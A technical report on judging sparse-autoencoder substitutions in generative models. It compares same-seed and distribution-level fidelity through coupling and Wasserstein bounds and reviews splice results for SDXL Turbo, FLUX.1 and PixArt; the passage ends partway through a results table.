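# Same Seed or Same Distribution: Judging Interpretability Substitutions in Generative Models

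## What is replaced, and two ways the result can match the original

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms that people can follow. Researchers can test an explanation by substitution. They replace an activation, the vector of numbers computed at some point in the network, with an approximation built from features they believe they understand, then check whether the network behaves as before. For a classifier, "as before" means the same label. For a generative model, which produces images, music, speech or text, the phrase is ambiguous because the same request has many good outputs.

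Suppose an image generator is given the prompt "a photo of a dog" and a seed, the random draw that settles which of the many possible dogs appears. The original model produces a terrier on a lawn. With the same prompt and seed, the altered model produces an equally good picture of a spaniel on a beach. A researcher who wanted the features to account for the terrier image will call the substitution a failure, because the approximation left out something that determined whether the model produced a terrier or a spaniel. But if the researcher wanted the features to account for the model's general ability to produce dog pictures, the substitution may be acceptable, provided that over many seeds the altered model produces each breed and setting about as often as the original did.

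### Generators as functions of a prompt and a seed

Both readings become precise if we write the generator as a function $y=G(x,z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the seed and $y$ the output. All the randomness is in $z$. When the seed is a random variable $Z$, the output $G(x,Z)$ is random too, and its distribution is called a pushforward. The probability of a set of outputs is the probability of drawing a seed that leads to an output in that set. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a number $u$ drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Its square falls in $[0,\tfrac14]$ with probability one half, because this happens exactly when $u$ is in $[0,\tfrac12]$. Likewise, the probability of a terrier is the share of seeds that give terriers.

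Most current generators belong to one of two families. Diffusion models, and the closely related flow models, start from an array of Gaussian noise and apply the same network repeatedly to move the array toward a finished output. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) ran the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 such steps in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. In models of this type, the coarse structure of the picture settles early and the detail comes late. SDXL Turbo, which its developers trained to imitate a slower model, needs between one and four steps. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines everything that follows. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so the "seed" has to mean the complete list of noise draws, and a fair comparison uses the same list for both models.

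The other family produces tokens one at a time, where a token is a fragment of text or a short slice of encoded sound. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a random number selects one, and that token is added to the input for the next position. The seed is the stream of random numbers, and what it means for two models to share it depends on the rule that turns a number into a token. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, each prompt has exactly one output, so reproducing that output is the same as reproducing the distribution.

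### The sparse autoencoder and the splice

The usual tool for building the approximation is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. In the version that Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained on SDXL Turbo, an encoder maps the activation $h\in\mathbb{R}^d$ to a list of coefficients $s$, and a decoder maps the coefficients back to a reconstruction $\hat h$:

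$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{act}})\big),\qquad \hat h=W^{\mathrm{dec}}s+b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero; ReLU then sets any negative entry to zero. The columns of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions $f_1,\dots,f_n$, so $\hat h$ is a constant vector plus at most $k$ of these directions, each scaled by its own strength. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small, with an auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped activating. In one of Surkov and colleagues' standard configurations, $h$ has 1,280 entries, the dictionary holds 5,120 features and $k$ is 10, so at most ten strengths and the indices of their features replace 1,280 numbers at each position of a 16 by 16 grid. Many of the features are easy to name. GPT-4o, which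 they used to caption the features, labelled one as glasses and sunglasses and another as yarn and knitting.

Splicing replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ while the model runs. Surkov and colleagues fitted their SAEs to what a transformer block adds to its input, so splicing changes the block's output from $D^{\mathrm{in}}+h$ to $D^{\mathrm{in}}+\hat h$ and leaves the input $D^{\mathrm{in}}$ unchanged. If the spliced model behaves well, this shows that the features capture enough of this one block's contribution, but not how much of the image depends on information that bypassed the block.

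The splice discards the error term $\varepsilon=h-\hat h$. A model that received both $\hat h$ and $\varepsilon$ would run exactly as the original does. Many experiments with SAE features keep the error term. To add glasses to a face, for example, one can add a multiple of the glasses direction $f$ to the original activation, which gives $\hat h+\varepsilon+\alpha f$. Surkov and colleagues made their edits this way so that small reconstruction errors would not disturb the analysis. Such an edit can show that a direction affects the image, but not that the features suffice to produce the image, because the error term is still present. Only the splice tests whether they suffice.

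It is tempting to skip the outputs altogether and judge the SAE by its explained variance, the share of the activation's variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ the mean activation. But later layers do not treat all directions alike: they may ignore a large error in one direction and amplify a small error in another. Repetition adds a further complication. A splice in a 50-step sampler acts at every step, and each step starts from what the previous one left behind. Yeung and colleagues measured something similar on activations alone. They encoded the activations at six points of the denoising process into one sparse code and tried to rebuild them. Given the true activation at the preceding point, their code and a linear predictor together explained 0.76 of the variance at the later points.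 When the whole sequence had to come from the code, so that an error at one point carried into all the later ones, the explained variance over the sequence was 0.47. They also found that a dictionary which reconstructed the raw activations less well was the better one for locating when a change entered the image, and concluded that reconstruction fidelity alone cannot rank dictionaries for interpretation. So there is no way around comparing outputs, and one has to decide how.

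### Per seed, per prompt, pooled

Let $\hat G$ be the spliced model and let $d(a,b)$ measure how different two outputs are. For images, $d$ might be LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Sample-level fidelity, the per-seed standard, requires a small value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,d\big(G(x,z),\hat G(x,z)\big),$$

the average distance between outputs that share both prompt and seed. The terrier has to come back as the same terrier.

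Distribution-level fidelity ignores which seed gave which output. Let $P_x$ be the distribution of $G(x,Z)$ over random seeds and $Q_x$ the distribution of $\hat G(x,Z)$. The per-prompt standard requires $P_x$ and $Q_x$ to be close for each prompt $x$, so a request for a dog must yield roughly the same range of dogs in roughly the same proportions. The pooled standard combines the outputs for all prompts and requires only that the mixtures $P=\mathbb{E}_x P_x$ and $Q=\mathbb{E}_x Q_x$ be close.

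An exact match per seed implies an exact match per prompt, which in turn implies an exact match of the pools. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose that users enter two prompts, "a dog" and "a cat", equally often, and that the splice exchanges them, so $\hat G(\text{dog},z)=G(\text{cat},z)$ and $\hat G(\text{cat},z)=G(\text{dog},z)$. Every output is then wrong for its prompt. But half of all outputs are still dogs, with the same breeds and backgrounds, and $P=Q$ exactly, so one cannot detect the fault from any statistic of the pooled images, however many one collects.

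In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) made such an exchange. They copied 10,000 images of simple shapes and swapped the labels of 30 per cent of the copies, always between two images that differed in a single attribute. A shape at horizontal position 4 might then carry the label of a shape at position 7. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the mean and covariance of their embeddings, stayed constant however large the mismatch grew, because the images had not changed. Their remedy is to attach an embedding of the label to each image's embedding before comparing the sets. The resulting distance also stayed constant when the label recorded only the shape's class, because moving or resizing a shape does not change its class. A conditional test can therefore detect only mismatches in information that its description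 of the condition includes.

Pooling outputs across prompts can also hide a loss of variety. Suppose the prompts are a thousand paraphrases of "a photo of a dog". For each paraphrase, the original model produces its full range of dogs as the seed varies, while the spliced model produces a single dog that doesn't change with the seed. If those thousand dogs happen to be a fair sample of the original's range, the spliced model's pooled outputs will nearly match the original's.

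Several metrics are designed for the per-prompt standard. *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance* (2021) averages the distance between conditional distributions and is presented as able, unlike FID, to identify realistic outputs that are unrelated to their inputs. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) applies the same idea to text prompts. A more direct method, Intra-FID, computes a separate FID for every condition and averages them. DeVries and colleagues objected that the computation grows with the number of conditions and that FID behaves badly on small samples; in 2019 they knew of no use of Intra-FID beyond class labels. Samples are small partly because real datasets typically have only one photograph per caption, but a researcher studying a splice has two generators and can draw as many seeds per prompt as the available compute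 allows.

In this report, "sample-level" always means pairing outputs by seed, but the term has a different meaning in the evaluation of synthetic data. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) uses "sample-level metric" for scores that judge each synthetic record against the whole body of real data, without pairing outputs by seed. For instance, its α-precision is the share of synthetic samples that fall inside the smallest region holding a fraction α of the real distribution. By that measure, the spaniel on the beach scores as well as the terrier, as long as both are typical dogs. Another of its scores, authenticity, penalizes samples that copy training records, which makes sense when the concern is privacy, whereas the per-seed standard rewards an output for matching its counterpart. Taken over all outputs and all values of the fractions, the paper's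 precision and recall curves are perfect only when the two distributions coincide, so they amount to a distribution-level test in this report's terms. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025), a survey, likewise contrasts population-level metrics with individual sample-level ones that compare specific synthetic and real data points.

### Why closeness per seed bounds the distance between distributions

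The per-seed standard and the distribution-level standards are connected through the notion of a coupling. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution over pairs $(a,b)$ in which $a$, taken alone, follows $P$ and $b$, taken alone, follows $Q$. Less formally, it is a rule for pairing the outputs of one model with the outputs of another without changing how often either model produces anything. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average paired distance that any such rule can achieve:

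$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)\sim\pi}\,d(a,b)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings and $p\ge 1$ sets how heavily large distances count. Wu traces the construction for one-dimensional quantities to a paper of 1957 by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who took the lower bound of a chosen distance over every joint law with the two given laws as its margins.

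Running both models on the same seed is one of these couplings. The pair $(G(x,Z),\hat G(x,Z))$ has $P_x$ as the distribution of its first member and $Q_x$ as that of its second, whatever the splice has done to the relation between them. A minimum over all couplings cannot exceed the value that one particular coupling gives. Averaging over prompts, and noting that a pairing within each prompt is also a pairing of the pools, one obtains

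$$W_p(P,Q)^p\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,W_p(P_x,Q_x)^p\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,d\big(G(x,z),\hat G(x,z)\big)^p .$$

The three terms differ in which outputs can be paired. On the right, each output is paired with the one that has the same prompt and seed. In the middle, it can be paired with any output for the same prompt. On the left, it can also be paired with outputs for other prompts, which is why exchanging cats and dogs makes the left side zero while the middle stays as large as the smallest distance that any pairing of cats with dogs can give. Sample-level fidelity therefore implies distribution-level fidelity in the same distance. The converse fails, since the right side may be large only because the shared seeds pair dissimilar outputs.

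*Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings* (Biswas and Mackey, 2021) uses this inequality to bound how far a fast, slightly biased sampling algorithm strays from an exact one. Estimating a Wasserstein distance from two separate sets of samples works poorly in high dimensions, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper instead runs both algorithms on common random numbers and reports the average paired distance as an upper bound. In a test with two Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, pairing unrelated draws gives a bound of $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$. Common random numbers gave a considerably lower bound, closer to the true distance than the estimate from separate samples. Much the same reasoning applies to the spliced generator. A small same-seed distance shows, with little computation, that the outputs match closely both seed by seed and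 in distribution, but a large one shows only that they differ seed by seed, so the distributions need a separate test.

### A rotation and a shrinkage

The same-seed and same-distribution standards can differ even for a very simple generator. Let the seed $z$ be drawn from the two-dimensional standard normal distribution, whose samples form a round cloud centred on the origin. Let the original model return the seed unchanged, so $G(z)=z$. There is only one prompt, so the per-prompt and pooled standards are the same.

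An identity from Fréchet's paper, which Wu reproduces, does most of the work. For two paired numbers $X$ and $Y$ with means $a$ and $a'$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ and correlation $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2=(a-a')^2+\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\sigma\sigma' r.$$

The means and standard deviations belong to the two distributions. The pairing enters only through $r$.

Suppose that the splice rotates every output by 90 degrees about the origin, so that $\hat G(z_1,z_2)=(-z_2,z_1)$. Because the cloud of outputs is round, the rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, and every distribution-level distance is exactly zero. For a given seed, however, each coordinate of the spliced output is uncorrelated with the same coordinate of the original output. With both standard deviations equal to 1 and $r=0$, the identity gives 2 for each coordinate and a mean squared same-seed distance of 4.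 This is also the mean squared distance between two draws from unrelated seeds ($2d$ with $d=2$, the formula behind Biswas and Mackey's bound for unrelated draws), so this average cannot distinguish the spliced model from one that ignores the seed.

The seed still determines the spliced model's output completely. If each seed in the original is paired with the same seed turned back by 90 degrees in the spliced model, every distance is zero. The same-seed distance can therefore be as large as the distance between unrelated seeds even when the two models differ only by a rotation of the seed. A turn by 180 degrees makes $r=-1$ and raises the mean squared distance to 8, twice the value for unrelated seeds, without changing the distribution.

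If the splice shrinks every output slightly towards the centre, $\hat G(z)=0.9z$, each output stays near its original. The mean squared same-seed distance is $0.1^2\times 2=0.02$, a root-mean-square distance of 0.14, against 2 for unrelated seeds. But the distribution is narrower, with its variance in each direction reduced from 1 to 0.81. By the inequality, the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between the two distributions is at most 0.14, and here it equals that bound. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that $W_2$ between one-dimensional Gaussians is the ordinary distance between their (mean, standard deviation) points, which gives 0.1 per coordinate and 0.14 for the two together. No other pairing of outputs gives a smaller root-mean-square distance than pairing by seed. This is a case of Brenier's theorem, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) uses to identify optimal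 maps between Gaussians.

Whether 0.14 is small depends on what one cares about. In the original cloud, 1.1 per cent of outputs lie more than 3 units from the centre. After the shrinkage, only 0.39 per cent do. These unusual outputs are about a third as common, although no output moved by more than a tenth of its distance from the centre. An SAE might have a similar effect if its features captured the common details and left the rare ones in the error term. Each picture would look almost the same as the original from the same seed, but the most unusual dogs would appear less often.

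The two distortions can also occur together, and same-seed distance then misleads in another way. If a splice rotates the output by 90 degrees and also shrinks it, so that $\hat G(z)=0.9\,(-z_2,z_1)$, the identity gives $1+0.81=1.81$ per coordinate, or 3.62 in all. The pure rotation gives 4, so ranking by same-seed distance favours the splice that has lost variety over the one that has lost nothing. This happens because, when the paired outputs are uncorrelated, moving the splice's outputs towards the mean lowers the average error.

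### When the two metrics look at different features

The inequality requires the same distance $d$ on both sides, and in practice this condition often fails. A researcher may report LPIPS for outputs paired by seed and a Fréchet distance for the distributions, each computed from a different network's features. Neither number then bounds the other. For example, suppose the outputs are points in the plane, the paired metric depends only on the first coordinate, and the distributional metric depends only on the second. If the splice multiplies the second coordinate by five, the paired distance is zero but the distributional distance is large.

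A weaker bound still holds if the distributional embedding $\varphi$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, meaning $\lVert\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\rVert\le L\,d(a,b)$ for all outputs $a$ and $b$. The distributional distance is then at most $L$ times the same-seed distance. For a deep network, $L$ is rarely known and may be too large for the bound to be useful. It is simpler to compute the same-seed distance again in the embedding that the distributional metric uses. According to *Computational Optimal Transport*, the Wasserstein distance between any two distributions is at least the distance between two Gaussians with their respective means and covariances. The Fréchet distance, in the squared form used for FID, therefore cannot exceed the mean squared same-seed distance in the same embedding. If it does by more than rounding error, and both numbers come from the same pairs of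 images, the code has a mistake.

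## An image generator compared seed by seed: SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues spliced SAE reconstructions into SDXL Turbo and compared the resulting images with the originals pair by pair. They first generated an image in a single denoising step for each of 100 random prompts from LAION-COCO, a large collection of web images with machine-written captions. They then generated the images again with a reconstruction spliced in at one transformer block, repeating this for four blocks and six SAE sizes. The blocks are named for their place in the U-net, the denoising network, which shrinks a grid of activations, processes it at a bottleneck and enlarges it again. The block down.2.1 is on the shrinking path, mid.0 is at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are on the enlarging path.

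The comparison is almost certainly paired by seed, although Surkov and colleagues do not state in the appendix reporting these results that both images in a pair started from the same noise. They do show difference images there, made by subtracting one picture from the other, which would make little sense for unrelated noise. They also say that the parallel runs in their editing benchmark share their noise.

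These are the results for the largest and smallest SAEs, where $k$ is the number of features that can be active at each grid position. Pixel distance is the sum of the absolute differences in red, green and blue, so its maximum is 765.

| SAE | Block | Explained variance | LPIPS | Mean pixel distance | Median pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=20$, 5,120 features | down.2.1 | 78.8% | 0.219 | 56.4 | 29.0 |
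| | mid.0 | 66.5% | 0.133 | 37.3 | 17.8 |
| | up.0.0 | 70.6% | 0.130 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| | up.0.1 | 74.2% | 0.110 | 30.3 | 17.2 |
| $k=5$, 640 features | down.2.1 | 56.0% | 0.338 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| | mid.0 | 43.4% | 0.203 | 52.6 | 26.8 |
| | up.0.0 | 44.8% | 0.228 | 55.9 | 30.7 |
| | up.0.1 | 50.3% | 0.207 | 52.7 | 34.5 |

### Why explained variance does not rank the blocks

In all six configurations, down.2.1 has the highest explained variance of the four blocks, and its splice changes the image the most. The small SAE for mid.0 loses more than half of the variance, yet its images are closer to the originals than those from the large SAE for down.2.1, by LPIPS and both pixel measures.

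A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Let $V$ be the explained variance as a fraction, $\sigma^2$ the total variance of the block's update, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to that update. For small errors, discarding the error term $\varepsilon$ changes the image by about $-J\varepsilon$, and the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert^2 = g\,\sigma^2\,(1-V),\qquad g=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2}.$$

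Explained variance gives only the last factor. An SAE that explains 80 per cent of a block's variance of 100 discards 20 units, while an SAE that explains 40 per cent of a variance of 10 discards 6. The amplification $g$, which depends on how later layers process the error, also differs between blocks.

Surkov and colleagues removed the blocks' updates one at a time and found that the blocks differed greatly in influence. Removing down.2.1's update changed the sizes, orientations and framing of objects. Removing mid.0's had a subtle effect that they found hard to describe. A splice at mid.0 may therefore leave the image nearly intact because the block matters little, even if the features are poor. One could check this by measuring LPIPS with the block's update removed and comparing it with LPIPS under the reconstruction. Surkov and colleagues show example images for the removals but give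 no distances.

Explained variance can also be misleading within a single block. For down.2.1, the SAE with $k=10$ and 5,120 features explains 73.7 per cent of the variance and gives an LPIPS of 0.258. The SAE with $k=20$ and 640 features explains less of the variance, 69.9 per cent, but gives a lower LPIPS of 0.229. The same reversal occurs in up.0.0 and up.0.1. Letting more features be active seems to preserve the image better than enlarging the dictionary does, even where the larger dictionary explains more variance, though the table has no error bars.

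*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer with 12 billion parameters. SAEs trained on its raw activations could explain more than 60 per cent of the variance even though over 99 per cent of their features were dead (hardly ever activated). A small set of features was enough because a few dozen directions held most of the variance. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance brought the share of dead features below 30 per cent. But neither the raw nor the rescaled variance measures how much a direction affects the image.

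Shabalin and colleagues nevertheless judged reconstruction by variance explained. They also scored how well a vision-language model could describe each feature, using an automated method, and tested steering by adding feature directions to the activations. None of these three evaluations runs FLUX.1 on the reconstruction alone. They computed variance explained as the squared correlation between original and reconstructed coordinates, so a reconstruction with every coordinate at half its original value would get a perfect score, even though splicing it in could change the image considerably. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its update. A splice there would be a harder test than the one on SDXL Turbo, because less information could bypass it.

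### What the image distances measure

Pixel distance only compares colours at the same location. If a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, the distance is large even though the picture looks the same. A slight darkening of the whole image also adds up across the pixels, while a small but disturbing change to a face barely increases the distance.

The mean and median together show how widely a change is spread. With the small SAEs, splices at mid.0 and up.0.1 have almost the same mean distance, but the median is 26.8 for mid.0 and 34.5 for up.0.1. The splice at up.0.1 therefore spreads its changes more evenly over the picture than the splice at mid.0 does. This fits the role Surkov and colleagues assign to up.0.1, filling in colour and texture.

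LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the two images inside a network trained to recognize objects. At each layer $l$ and position $(i,j)$, one scales the activation vectors of the two images to unit length, giving $\hat a^l_{ij}$ and $\hat b^l_{ij}$, and computes

$$d(a,b)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat a^l_{ij}-\hat b^l_{ij})\big\rVert^2,$$

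where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ come from fitting the distance to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks more like a reference patch. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and follows edges and textures better than pixel distance does. It still compares like positions, however, so the same terrier on the other side of the lawn counts as a large change. Averaging over positions also gives little weight to a small object, even if the prompt was about that object.

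Embedding distances compare images after reducing each one to a single vector. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so it tends to neglect what captions rarely mention, such as the exact position of a tree. DINO learns from images without captions. DreamSim starts from embeddings of this kind and adjusts them to match people's judgments of which of two synthetic images is more like a third, which makes it more sensitive to pose and layout than CLIP. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025), a paper on choosing seeds for diffusion models, uses LPIPS to measure differences in appearance and cosine distance between embeddings to measure differences in meaning. A splice that turned the terrier into a spaniel in the same pose might have a low LPIPS and a larger embedding distance, while one that moved the terrier across the lawn could do the opposite.

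### The different-seed baseline

Surkov and colleagues describe the effect of the splice as "minor deviations" and the LPIPS scores as fairly low. The image examples support this description for down.2.1 with $k=10$ and 5,120 features, where LPIPS is 0.258. But LPIPS has no units and no value at which two images become unrelated, so the score has no meaning by itself.

Another table in the same paper shows why a similarity score needs a reference point. The average CLIP similarity is 0.57 for random pairs of images and 0.89 in a row labelled "Same Prompt". The paper does not define this row, but it presumably compares images that share a prompt and differ in seed. If so, a spliced model with a CLIP similarity of 0.89 to the original would seem nearly perfect, even though its images would be no closer to the original's than images the original generates from a different seed.

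A paired score therefore needs the distance between two images that the original model makes from the same prompt with different seeds. *Determinism of Randomness* gives the usual estimate for $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of one prompt:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Dividing the average same-seed distance by $D$ gives a ratio near 0 when the spliced model returns nearly the same image, and near 1 when splicing changes the image about as much as drawing a new seed does. For down.2.1 with the large SAE, the LPIPS of 0.219 would give a ratio of 0.37 if $D$ were 0.6, which would suggest that much of the original image survives. If $D$ were 0.3, the ratio would be 0.73, which would suggest that most of what the seed determines is lost.

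The baseline varies widely between prompts. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) generated 100 images for each of five prompts and averaged the DreamSim distance over all pairs. For the SDXL base model, the average was 0.233 for a cute puppy and 0.484 for a person. For a distilled version, trained to produce images in fewer steps, the averages were 0.199 and 0.347. A same-seed distance of 0.2 in the distilled model would therefore about equal the seed-to-seed distance for puppies but be only 58 per cent of it for people. Video prompts can differ even more. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), the DINO diversity of a 50-step video model over eight seeds was 0.113 for a boy lighting sparklers and 0.607 for a hanging plant in a ceramic pot. Computing the ratio for each prompt is therefore safer than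 dividing one overall average by another.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) gives some reason to expect a low baseline for SDXL Turbo, which is itself a distilled model. The paper selected sets of four seeds to make the images for a prompt as different as possible, which widened the range of compositions in Stable Diffusion 2.0 but not in SDXL Turbo. If the seed has less influence on composition in SDXL Turbo, its images for one prompt will tend to be closer together, and an LPIPS of 0.219 will be a larger share of the distance between any two of them.

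The splice table contains no different-seed distance. Computing one would require as little as one extra image per prompt, at one denoising step each. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) gives an example of how to report this. It compares images from different diffusion models under the same noise and under independent noise, and finds that the pixel distance is significantly smaller when the noise is the same. For a splice, the independent-noise comparison would pair original and spliced images from different seeds. Including it guards against the shrinkage problem described earlier, in which a loss of variety lowers the same-seed distance.

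### What 100 pairs can show about the distributions

Surkov and colleagues report no distribution-level metric for the splice, and their 100 images were too few for FID, the most common one. FID uses the covariance of an image embedding that normally has 2,048 coordinates. A covariance estimated from 100 images has a rank of at most 99, so it assigns zero variance to at least 1,949 independent directions in which real images vary. The FID estimate is also biased by an amount that depends on the number of images. Gandikota and Bau used 100 images per prompt for their average pairwise distances, but for FID they used COCO-30k, a set of 30,000 captioned photographs.

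Pairing the images by seed would make a small FID even less informative, because 100 nearly identical pairs would give a low FID whether or not they represented the model's range of outputs. Using one seed per prompt also makes it impossible to measure variety within a prompt.

By the coupling argument, the paired scores do limit how far apart the two distributions can be. Under the best pairing, the average LPIPS is at most about 0.219 for down.2.1 and 0.110 for up.0.1. Judging whether these limits are tight enough to be useful again requires the missing baseline.

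### Whether composition or detail changes

The effect of a splice depends on when and where it acts. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the active features to predict where each object named in the prompt would appear in the finished image, and scored the predictions by intersection over union (the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area they cover). The score was already about 0.26 at the first step, before the model's own estimate of the image showed anything recognizable, and it levelled off by the middle step.

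Their interventions fit this timeline. In the early steps, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and weakening them elsewhere. In the middle steps, they could no longer change the layout. When they tried to place a book in the top left quarter, a teacup there turned into a book and the large book in the scene stayed where it was. Applying style features early changed the composition without producing the intended style, while applying them in the middle steps changed the style and left the objects in place. In the final steps, both kinds of intervention altered only minor textures.

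Tinaz and colleagues did not run the model on reconstructions, but reconstruction errors would probably follow the same pattern. An error in the first steps can move objects, while the same error near the end can change little more than texture. An LPIPS score for a 50-step generator therefore means little unless the researcher says which steps the splice covered.

SDXL Turbo generates each image in one pass in this experiment, so the work is divided among blocks. Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 determines the composition, up.0.0 adds local detail and up.0.1 fills in colour and texture, while the role of mid.0 is less clear. This would help explain why the splice at down.2.1 has the highest LPIPS despite having the best reconstruction. If the composition shifts, positions in the two images no longer correspond, and LPIPS measures the mismatch across the whole picture.

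These blocks might rank in opposite orders under the two standards of fidelity. Suppose the splice at down.2.1 gives each seed a different but equally plausible layout, while the splice at up.0.1 makes every texture slightly too smooth. Then up.0.1 would do better in a same-seed comparison, and down.2.1 would do better in a comparison of distributions. The changes in layout would cancel out across images, but the smoothing would shift them all in the same direction. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happens.

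### Edits that keep the error term

Surkov and colleagues edited the intact activations, which was prudent given their own measurements. In one experiment they took images that strongly activate a feature and added five times the feature's own activation. For mid.0, this changed the average pixel by about 33 inside the area where the feature was active and about 15 outside it. Splicing mid.0 with $k=10$ and 5,120 features changed the average pixel by 44. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the reconstruction error could easily have hidden the effect of the edit. Tinaz and colleagues also edited the intact activations, for the same reason.

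The editing benchmark comes closer to a test of sufficiency. Surkov and colleagues ran two prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, from the same noise. Within the region that contained the animal, they subtracted features of the bunny and added features of the pig. If one exchanges all the features at full strength, the bunny's activation becomes

$$h_{\text{bunny}}-\hat h_{\text{bunny}}+\hat h_{\text{pig}}=\hat h_{\text{pig}}+\varepsilon_{\text{bunny}}.$$

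Everything transferred from the pig comes through the features. Exchanging more features brought the result closer to that of exchanging the whole activations, up to the SAE's reconstruction error. The features therefore encode much of what distinguishes the two animals. But the edit keeps the bunny's error term and the original activations in the rest of the image. The SAEs in this benchmark also had $k=160$, which the splice table does not cover.

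In one experiment, Surkov and colleagues left out the error term. They gave the model an empty prompt and replaced the whole update of down.2.1 with a single feature direction. The resulting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, compared with 0.21 for images that strongly activate the feature and 0.12 for random images. A single feature can therefore evoke its subject without the error term. However, the experiment tests neither standard of fidelity, because it compared the generated images with a caption rather than with an image or a set of images from the original model.

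None of these experiments involves editing a model that is running on the reconstruction. A test would generate a face from $\hat h$ and again from $\hat h+\alpha f$ with the same seed, where $f$ is the direction for glasses, then check whether glasses appear and the face stays the same. If the edit worked only on the intact activation, the effect of the glasses feature would depend on something the SAE did not capture.

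## Diffusion models judged by their denoising loss: PixArt and diffusion language models

Researchers can also judge a splice without generating an image. During training, a known amount of noise is added to a real image, and the diffusion model learns to predict that noise from the result. Its average squared error is the denoising loss, which researchers can compute for the original model and again with the reconstruction spliced in. This takes less compute than generating images, because each measurement needs a single pass through the network instead of a full run of 20 or 50 steps. But the loss measures each model's error on real data, not how much the two models' predictions differ.

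### TIDE: 28 layers of PixArt

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, used this test on PixArt, a text-to-image diffusion model built from 28 transformer layers. They trained a separate SAE for each layer on 80,000 captioned images. To collect activations, they added noise to a real image and ran the network once. Activations vary greatly with the noise level, so TIDE rescales and shifts each one by amounts that depend on the timestep $t$:

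$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t).$$

They also tried training on a random sixteenth of the tokens (image patches) in each layer. These are the reconstruction figures, averaged over the 28 layers:

| SAE | Training error (MSE) | Training cosine | Held-out error (MSE) | Held-out cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0033 | 0.968 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.970 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
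| TIDE | 0.0031 | 0.970 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled tokens | 0.0025 | 0.972 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The squared errors are hard to interpret without the variance of the activations. The cosine of 0.964 means that about 7 per cent of an activation's squared length lies outside the direction of its reconstruction. The dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5 per cent. If that is the share of features active at once, each token uses about 3,700 of them, compared with at most 20 in the SDXL Turbo splices. A good reconstruction from thousands of features is weaker evidence that a short list of nameable features would be enough.

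Huang and colleagues then put the reconstructions back into PixArt and recomputed the denoising loss. They describe the loss as comparable to the original model's and better than with other types of SAE, but they show it only in a plot and give no numbers in the text.

### Tests on generated images in the AAAI version

The preprint reports no metric on generated images. When Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) published *TIDE* at the AAAI conference, they added three. One is FID against photographs from the COCO dataset. Another is an alignment score, which measures whether the image agrees with a prompt that combines several objects or attributes. The third is the success rate of prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, which they used to judge safety edits rather than plain reconstructions. The first two bear on the splice:

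| PixArt with | FID | Alignment, colour | Alignment, texture | Alignment, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | 7.30 | 0.688 | 0.708 | 0.412 |
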